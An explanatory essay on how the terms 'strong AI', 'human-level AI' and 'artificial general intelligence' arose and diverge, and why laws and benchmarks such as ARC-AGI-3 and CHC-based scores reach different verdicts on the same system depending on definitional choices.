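# "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI": what the terms mean and why law cannot treat them as synonyms

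## Where the three terms came from and what each first meant

"Strong AI", "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are names for artificial intelligence that is more capable, or more like a mind, than specialised software such as a chess program. "Strong AI" began in 1980 as a philosophical claim about minds. "Human-level AI" came into use among computer scientists as a standard of performance, and the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races. These early texts give little support for treating the names as interchangeable, though many writers now do. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that people sometimes use "strong AI" more or less interchangeably with the other two.

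Using these terms loosely does little harm in conversation, because a listener can ask the speaker what she means, but a reader can't do that with a statute or a contract. When one of these terms appears in a legal rule, someone has to work out which companies and systems the rule applies to, and the answer can depend on which meaning they choose.

### Strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle distinguished two views, which he called weak AI and strong AI. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because a psychologist can write a theory of human thinking as a program and run it to test the theory more rigorously than before. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things, and that the program also explains how human beings understand.

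His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions the story did not answer directly. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story does not mention it. Schank's program could give similar answers because it stored information about how restaurants work. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

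Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, he follows the rules, and the symbols he hands back are indistinguishable from a native speaker's answers. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does, so running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

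This is the Chinese Room argument, and people have disputed it ever since. One early objection, which Searle heard at Berkeley and called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook and scratch paper) understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains a second subsystem, which does understand Chinese. Searle thought their only grounds for this were the man's good answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding was the point in dispute.

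Searle grants at the outset that a computer could perform perfectly, and nothing in his paper limits what computers can do. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that do. But he denies that running a program is sufficient for thinking. So someone can reject strong AI, in its first sense, and still expect computers to outperform people at everything.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, kept the two labels but drew the distinction differently. Its weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent. Its strong AI hypothesis is that machines that act this way are actually thinking, not just simulating thought. The strong hypothesis stays close to Searle's, but weak AI has changed from a remark about research tools in psychology to a claim about what machines can achieve.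 A machine that did every job in the economy without thinking would therefore confirm only the *weak* hypothesis, though most people would not guess that from the word.

### Human-level AI

Computer scientists had talked about human-level AI since the field began, usually without a test for it. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the 1955 proposal that brought the phrase "artificial intelligence" into print, offered a criterion. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine their goal so that humans still did some of the work a human-level program would have to do itself. In his terms, they had settled for a "bounded informatic situation" instead of the common-sense one.

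An informatic situation is, roughly, the information a reasoner has to work with and what it may take for granted. In a physics exercise about a falling ball, the theory fixes in advance which quantities matter (height, time, gravity), and a program given those quantities can compute the answer. If the ball is instead rolling off a balcony towards a parked pram, it may matter whether the pram is empty, whether there's an awning in between, or whether somebody is close enough to catch the ball. No theory lists all the relevant facts. This is a common-sense situation, in which the reasoner doesn't know beforehand which facts are relevant. By McCarthy's criterion, a program falls short of human level if a person has to frame the problem before it can start, however well it then calculates.

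In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* and the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* both reproduce the passage.

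This test is much easier to apply than asking whether a machine understands, but it leaves a lot undefined. Nilsson writes that human-level machines should do "many of the things" humans do, but his test refers to "the jobs". *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that he also relaxed the requirement later in his article, so that programs need only the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not employers ever use them that way. A machine could then pass while everyone still has a job, and some expert would have to judge whether it has that potential.

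Nilsson argued for building general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and against automating the jobs one at a time with special-purpose programs. But the employment test measures only the fraction of jobs that machines can do, so ten thousand separate programs, each good at one job and useless at the rest, would score as well as one system that learned them all. If "human-level AI" means passing this test, it doesn't strictly require a general intelligence.

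### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, worried about military competition between states that could automate weapons production. Most of the paper concerns molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom with self-copying machines. A late section on AI defines the term as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

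He added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other ability that their application doesn't require. He cared about whether they could replace humans in work ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle, which is nearly the reverse of Searle's interest. Gubrud also doubted that a machine would ever be exactly at the human level. A computer that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability immediately, because it would never tire, would have instant access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

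AI researchers seem not to have noticed the paper, and others later came up with the term separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that his working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative because specialised AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but had no better suggestion. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that Gubrud used the phrase first, Legg came up with it for the book, and he himself spread it, which largely matches the evidence.

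Goertzel spread the term "AGI" by building a research community, with a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and an annual conference from 2008. When Muehlhauser asked how far the new field continued earlier discussions of human-level AI by McCarthy, Nilsson and others, Goertzel replied that it was important not to found the effort on them. He said those discussions tended to tie the goal to a particular approach, and he wanted a community that was neutral about methods. So Goertzel, who did most to popularise "AGI", meant the term partly to mark a break with "human-level AI".

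The early definitions also differed in content. The one that *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* credits to Goertzel and Legg describes systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones that they didn't know about when they were made. It doesn't compare these systems with humans, although Goertzel and Pennachin certainly had human-level systems and better in mind for the book. Gubrud's definition compares machines with the human brain and leaves out self-understanding. "AGI" therefore had two meanings before AGI became a field, and it has gained more definitions since.

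Goertzel avoided the phrase "strong AI" partly because, as he noted at the time, it was already being used in two senses. Searle had distinguished strong AI from weak AI by whether the computer has a mind. In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong" AI to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, and contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Kurzweil's distinction was therefore about how many things a machine can do. Goertzel's other reason was that "weak AI" seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built, for instance, the chess computer Deep Blue.

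The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a fourth term, "superintelligence", for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In principle, this is a far higher standard than the other three terms set, but *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University's website, gives almost exactly this definition for AGI and puts "strong AI" in brackets after it.

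### Two systems that pull the terms apart

The differences in wording may matter because, as two imagined examples show, a system could meet one definition without meeting the rest.

The Chinese Room thought experiment can be extended to a system, here called the worker, that does every job in the labour market as well as people do or better. It drafts contracts, diagnoses patients, runs mines and plans battles, all by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. Whether the worker is possible is debatable, because someone persuaded by the systems reply would say that a system this competent does understand. But they would need an argument to get from performance to understanding, which shows that the two ideas are different.

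For the opposite case, suppose that the supporters of strong AI were right that Schank's program understood its restaurant stories, and that it was even dimly conscious. Strong AI would have been vindicated in the 1970s by a program that could only answer questions about simple stories and that no employer would have hired to do a person's job.

| Meaning of the term | The worker, which understands nothing | The restaurant program, if it understands |
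|---|---|---|
| Strong AI (Searle) | No | Yes |
| Strong AI (Kurzweil) | Yes | No |
| Human-level AI (Nilsson's employment test) | Yes | No |
| AGI (Gubrud) | Yes | No |
| AGI (Goertzel and Legg) | Depends on what "self-understanding" means | No |

The top two rows are awkward because they contain the same phrase, "strong AI". The two uses also differ in a way the table doesn't show. Searle means a thesis, a claim about programs in general that is either true or false. Kurzweil uses the phrase for a kind of machine, and only a machine can need a licence or an inspection.

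### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers call a rule *overinclusive* when it covers cases it has no reason to cover, and *underinclusive* when it misses cases of the kind it was made for. A stock example, which goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose the town made the rule to protect people on the paths from fast and heavy machines. The rule is overinclusive because it bans an ambulance coming for someone who has collapsed and, read literally, a child's pedal car, though the town has no reason to keep either out. It is also underinclusive, because a horse isn't a vehicle and the rule therefore allows a rider to gallop one down the main path. A single word, here "vehicle", can fit a rule's purpose badly in both ways at once, and nobody can tell that it does without knowing the purpose.

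The choice of term also matters in AI law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that statutory definitions set the scope of a law and of an agency's power to enforce it. Courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists mean, and specialists themselves use "strong AI" in two senses.

Suppose a legislature worried about very capable machines requires a licence for "strong AI" without defining the phrase. On Kurzweil's meaning, the company that built the worker needs a licence and the owner of the restaurant program doesn't, which is presumably what the legislature wanted. On Searle's meaning, the owner of the restaurant program needs one and the company that built the worker doesn't. The rule is then underinclusive because it misses the worker, and overinclusive because it catches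 a harmless program. A regulator would have to settle a dispute in the philosophy of mind before enforcing it. The worker's owner could also cite the Chinese Room in its defence. If Searle is right, no program is ever enough to make a mind, so a company that makes only programs never needs a licence.

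## The choices hidden in a definition of AGI

A legislature could spare its regulator a dispute about minds by defining AGI in the law, but it would have to choose a definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Whether a system qualifies depends largely on these choices. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

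OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI more fully, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's 2026 principles give AGI less weight.) Almost every word in the Charter's definition is a choice, and changing one at a time shows how much each matters.

### Minds, tasks and shares

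OpenAI's definition concerns what systems do, so the worker in the earlier example, which does every job and understands nothing, could qualify. The worker would fail if the definition also required systems to understand their work, even though its output would be the same. Searle's "strong AI" requires a mind. By contrast, according to a note in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the word "knowledge" doesn't imply understanding when used in AI.

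"Economically valuable work" includes bricklaying and nursing as well as office work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts only non-physical tasks. A system that could do any office job but couldn't lay a brick might therefore be AGI under that definition but not under OpenAI's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that if a definition includes physical tasks, an AI system could be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. *Physical AI* (2026) treats "physical AGI", which must act effectively across different tasks, environments and bodies, as a separate goal.

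The word "valuable" also excludes some capabilities. A machine that excelled at designing pathogens but was useless at everything else would do hardly any economically valuable work, so a law that used OpenAI's phrase to define dangerous machines would miss it. Some researchers start from cognition instead of work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also writing for Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, which people use whether or not they are paid.

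The next choice is how many of the tasks a system must do. OpenAI chose "most". The common definition in *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses "the vast majority", and other authors use "all". "Most" means more than half, but whether a system meets that threshold depends on what is counted. Suppose desk work takes up 45% of a country's working hours and earns 60% of its wages. A machine that did all the desk work and nothing else would do most of the country's work if the regulator counted wages, but less than half if it counted hours. Counting tasks is no easier, because answering the post could be one task or fifty. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the general point that there is no canonical distribution of tasks against which to measure a "human level".

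### Which human

Whether a system meets a definition of AGI can depend on which people the definition compares it with. Suppose a system drafts wills about as well as the median solicitor. It easily outperforms the median adult, who has probably never drafted a will, but it falls short of the bar set by Shah and colleagues, which is the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

A definition can also compare a machine with one person or with the best person at each task. In an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, the writer asks which human could perform surgery, write poetry, fix a car engine and prove theorems, all at a specialist's level. Nobody can, and authors disagree about whether AGI must. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and expressly rejects a superhuman aggregate of everything such adults know. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and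 superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accepts the aggregate for "full" AGI, which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He concedes that no human has this type of intelligence. His "weak" AGI performs at average human level, and he gives language models from 2024 as examples. Even within his essay, whether AGI already exists depends on which human standard is used.

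It also matters whether the machine must match humans or beat them. OpenAI's Charter uses the word "outperform", so a system exactly as good as people at everything would not meet its definition.

### Autonomy, cost and speed

OpenAI doesn't define "highly autonomous", but an ISO/IEC technical standard defines "autonomous". Under that standard, a system is autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that only functions without human intervention, under specified conditions, is "automated". By these definitions, software that ran a company's payroll for ten years without human intervention would not be autonomous.

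OpenAI probably meant something plainer, such as being able to work for long stretches without help. But if a court used the standard's meaning to fill the gap, a developer could keep its system from being AGI, however much work the system did, by making sure it could change neither its goals nor its intended domain of use.

Other authors leave autonomy out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. They say their definition emphasises measurable performance rather than autonomous pursuit of goals. A machine that did most work well, but only when a person assigned each task and checked the result, could therefore be AGI under the RAND study's definition but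 not under OpenAI's. It might still fit the description on another page of OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work in that description.

Most definitions of AGI ignore cost. A system that kept accounts as well as an accountant but cost £2,000 an hour to run would match human performance, yet hardly anyone would use it. Some surveys instead ask experts about machines that do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers, and this system would fail that test on price alone. If a legal trigger included a cost condition, a fall in the price of electricity or chips could bring a system within the law and impose a duty on its owner, even though nobody had altered the system.

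For some tasks, speed is part of doing the job well. An air traffic controller who takes a day to answer a pilot asking to land has done the job badly, even if the answer is correct. A slow system could still draft wills well, so whether it counts as AGI could depend on whether the definition requires human speed.

### One system or several

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither specified a definition, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Within days, OpenAI also announced a proposed proof of a famous problem in mathematics, which made the claims look stronger. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points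 out that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

The proof counts towards AGI if a definition covers what a company's systems can do together, but if it covers only a single system, the proof counts only for the other model. Nilsson's employment test allows a collection of systems, as the earlier example of ten thousand separate programs showed. ISO/IEC define AGI as a type of AI system, so one system must have the whole range.

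Anyone defining AGI also has to decide what counts as one system. A company could sell fifty specialised models behind a single chat window, with a small program routing each request to the right one. Customers would see one system, but the company's lawyers could tell a regulator that it was fifty narrow ones. Even a single model's abilities depend on the software around it. On one test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether that software counts as part of the system.

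### Learning, and use outside the laboratory

The early definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* credits to Goertzel and Legg instead, requires a system to learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was made. The definition in OpenAI's Charter has no such requirement. A system that had mastered every existing job on the day of its release but could never learn another could satisfy OpenAI's definition that day, but would never satisfy Goertzel's. As new kinds of work replaced the old, it might gradually stop being AGI in OpenAI's sense too. A machine that knew very little at release but could learn any job in a month, as a bright school-leaver might, would satisfy Goertzel's definition but not, at first, OpenAI's. Aguilera Briones puts definitions that measure output and definitions that measure learning in separate families,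 even when both use the words "human-level".

Learning can mean more than one thing. ISO/IEC use "continuous learning" for incremental training while a system is in operation. A model that follows an instruction only until the conversation ends isn't learning in that sense, though it may look that way to the user. In *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Tom's Guide reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists continuous learning and memory among the problems researchers must still solve before AGI.

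The last choice is whether to define AGI by what a system can do or by what it has changed. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and they define AGI by capability alone. A machine that operates as well as a surgeon would have the capability but almost no effect if no insurer would cover a hospital that used it. Which measure a law should use depends on its purpose. Evidence of economic effects will come too late for a law meant to have dangerous systems inspected before their release, while capability in a laboratory is the wrong thing to measure if the law is meant to support people who lose their jobs.

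### Eight definitions compared

The table reflects only the wording of each definition, not what its authors argued elsewhere. The main ISO/IEC definition of AGI is a system that "addresses a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance". According to a note to that entry, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. Both senses include physical actions, because the standard's definition of "task" does.

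| Definition | What counts | How much of it | Compared with whom | Autonomy | Cost and speed | One system? | Learning | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans", whom it must outperform | High | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC, main sense | Tasks, physical or cognitive | A broad range | Nobody; "satisfactory" is enough | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
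| ISO/IEC, stronger sense | Tasks, physical or cognitive | All | "A human" | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Ability |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Complex problems, plus self-understanding | A variety | Nobody | Self-control | Not stated | Yes | Required | Ability |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs | A measured fraction | Acceptable work | Complete automation | Not stated | No | Not stated | Ability |
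| Searle's strong AI | A mind | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Non-physical tasks | A wide range | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sarma and colleagues, RAND | Economically valuable work | Most | "Human level" | Not required | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ability |

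Where the table has "not stated", a regulator applying the definition would have to supply an answer, and a company that disliked the answer could challenge it in court. The filled cells can also be ambiguous. In the stronger ISO/IEC sense, "a human" could mean an ordinary person, or it could mean that the machine must be able to do every task that at least one human can do. The second reading requires a machine that can both dance in a ballet and repair a heart valve.

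Congress has passed a statute that uses the term AGI without stating any of the choices a definition would make. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee whose duties include making policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. This probably does little harm, because the duty falls on officials who can decide among themselves what to study. A private company facing a penalty that depended on the undefined term would have more reason to object.

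### A system that does desk work

A company might sell a system that does 90% of desk tasks as well as the median worker who does them. The system would cost ten times as much as the worker and retain nothing after a task ends.

This system meets the main ISO/IEC definition, since the desk tasks it can do cover a broad range and a median worker's performance is presumably satisfactory. Many chatbots already in use arguably meet it too, so a licensing law with this definition might also bind their makers. The system clearly fails the stronger ISO/IEC sense, because it can't do the remaining desk tasks or any physical ones. It also fails Google DeepMind's definition, because it performs like a median worker, far below the 99th percentile.

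A system that only matches the median worker probably fails OpenAI's definition too, though more narrowly. It hasn't outperformed humans in any ordinary sense, even if it does better than almost half of them. If it were slightly better, the dispute would be over whether it was "highly autonomous" and whether it did "most" economically valuable work.

RAND's definition requires a system only to match human performance and doesn't require autonomy, so whether this system qualifies depends on how "most" is measured. In the imaginary country, desk work accounts for 60% of wages and 45% of hours. If the tasks the system can't do are typical of desk work in pay and length, the 90% it can do accounts for 54% of all wages but about 40% of all hours. The system therefore qualifies by wages but not by hours, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

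Nilsson's test counts jobs, while the description of the system counts tasks. Suppose there are a thousand desk jobs, each with ten different tasks, and the system can't do a thousand of the ten thousand tasks. If every job includes one of those tasks, the system can't do any job completely. If those tasks all belong to the same hundred jobs, it can do the other nine hundred. If they are spread at random, it can do about 350, because the chance that a job includes none of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or roughly 35%. In every case the system fails the full test, which also includes jobs away from a desk, but its score for progress could reflect anywhere from zero to nine hundred of these desk jobs.

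Goertzel and Pennachin's definition doesn't settle whether the system is an AGI. The system could read the manual for an unfamiliar program, use the program correctly all afternoon, and have to read the manual again the next morning. That counts as learning to solve a new problem only if learning doesn't have to last, and the description of the system doesn't show whether it understands itself. The system would fare worse under *A Definition of AGI*, which counts long-term memory storage as part of the basic machinery of cognition. Searle's question of whether the system has a mind also stays open, because its performance, price and forgetfulness don't answer it.

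The system's price doesn't affect whether it counts as AGI under any of these definitions, unless a court reads cost into the word "outperform". An employer, however, would ask about price first. If the system came to cost a tenth as much as a worker, many offices would buy it, and it would still be AGI under one of the eight definitions.

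## Why tests of AGI disagree about the same system

Testing whether a system is AGI requires turning a definition into tasks, running them and combining the results, and each step involves new choices. According to Aguilera Briones, three of the most cited recent attempts measure different things. One compares a system's performance with that of skilled people, another checks for the mental abilities that psychologists test in humans, and the third looks at how efficiently a system learns something new.

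### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a grid. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Level 0 is no AI. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general, so a grammar checker can be Expert Narrow AI while a chatbot is Emerging AGI.

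"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated general, a system must reach the required level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need to have a body, be conscious or have been deployed.

"Levels of AGI" classified systems as of September 2023. It placed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at Emerging AGI because they wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but were worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level the paper describes as closest to many earlier ideas of AGI. The paper matches OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent.

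These placements were approximate, and the paper notes that unambiguous ones would require a standard set of tasks. Suppose a system writes at the 95th percentile of skilled adults but interprets pictures at only the 20th. If six of the ten tasks on one evaluator's list involve writing, the system performs at Expert level on most of them and could count as Expert AGI. If six of the ten on another evaluator's list involve pictures, it is only Emerging AGI, two levels lower, even if both evaluators agree about every result.

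Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as all or nothing, and their levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. These levels would describe the writing system better, though someone would still have to choose the tasks.

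Google DeepMind has since published a plan for the measurement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It would test systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. A percentile therefore means something different than it did in 2023, when systems were compared only with people who had the skill.

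The plan doesn't yet include scores for real systems, and the paper's three profiles describe hypothetical ones. According to the paper, existing tests leave large gaps, especially in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, does score real systems. It relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many ability tests vary together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each broad ability into narrower ones. Co-author Kevin McGrew had earlier listed sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the team left out six physical or sensory ones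 and formed ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points, and a system with all hundred points is AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
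| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points in each row come from narrower tests. Mathematics, for instance, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-5 got all ten, while GPT-4 got two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability.

An evaluator might test memory storage by asking a system to recall a shopping list, or summarise the ending of a draft novel, that the user showed it the day before. Neither model could do this to any appreciable extent. Developers often work around this by feeding the model a long record at the start of each session or giving it a search tool. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns against mistaking them for real breadth. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test the whole system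 with its built-in tools, although they concede that a system able to search the internet for historical facts is no longer showing that it remembers them. If a company sold GPT-5 with a digital notebook attached, the two methods could give different results on whether it remembers anything.

The total also depends on how the evaluator combines the parts. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component, and they warn that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would be severely impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. An evaluator who took the comparison literally and used only the lowest of the ten results would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, although GPT-5's total is 57.

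The authors accept that equal weights are one choice among many. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but its formula for generality is

G = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no ability to sense or move would score 50% under this formula. It could score 100% under *A Definition of AGI*, because that paper doesn't count motor skills or touch.

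Psychological tests have been used with people for long enough to show how to run them consistently, but as Aguilera Briones points out, that doesn't show that they measure the same property in a machine. A person who can do calculus can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, so an examiner rarely needs to check. But GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage. We can infer a person's other abilities from a test score, but the same inference may not hold for a machine with that score.

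### Learning something new

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, objects to treating performance as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. On his view, a model trained on much of the internet could be like a student who has memorised every past paper, and who may get full marks in an exam but be lost when the questions change.

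The tests therefore use puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to prepare for. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the series, reported that 1,455 teams took part in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 and that the best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win.

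ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation set a human baseline for this test by recruiting about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. This efficiency matters to ARC Prize because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

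GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

These two scores are only the best results. ARC Prize ran Astra at several reasoning-effort settings, and on the Standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. At maximum effort with that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, contrary to ARC Prize's expectation that action efficiency would continue to distinguish people from machines.

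OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores close to the maximum. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Huang and Brockman were referring to the same model when they said AGI had arrived.

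Press reports made the jump look even bigger by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, as TNW pointed out while admitting that it had made the same mistake. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities. It described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%, though this is a vendor's report on its own product.

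Which harness is fairer depends on what the tester wants to know. People playing the games could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, which is a reason to let a model keep its reasoning too. But the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Standard score is probably more useful to someone choosing between models, while a regulator who wants to know what customers can do with Astra should care more about the 99.9%.

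Neither number shows how close Astra is to AGI. ARC Prize designs its tests to find things that people can do and machines can't. A machine that fails a test has such a gap, and one that passes may still have other gaps. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

### The case that AGI is already here

Some writers think it is a mistake to wait for a decisive test. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the definition they start from: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining the brain, and should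 judge machines the same way. On this view, no single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of that evidence, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a Turing test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be.

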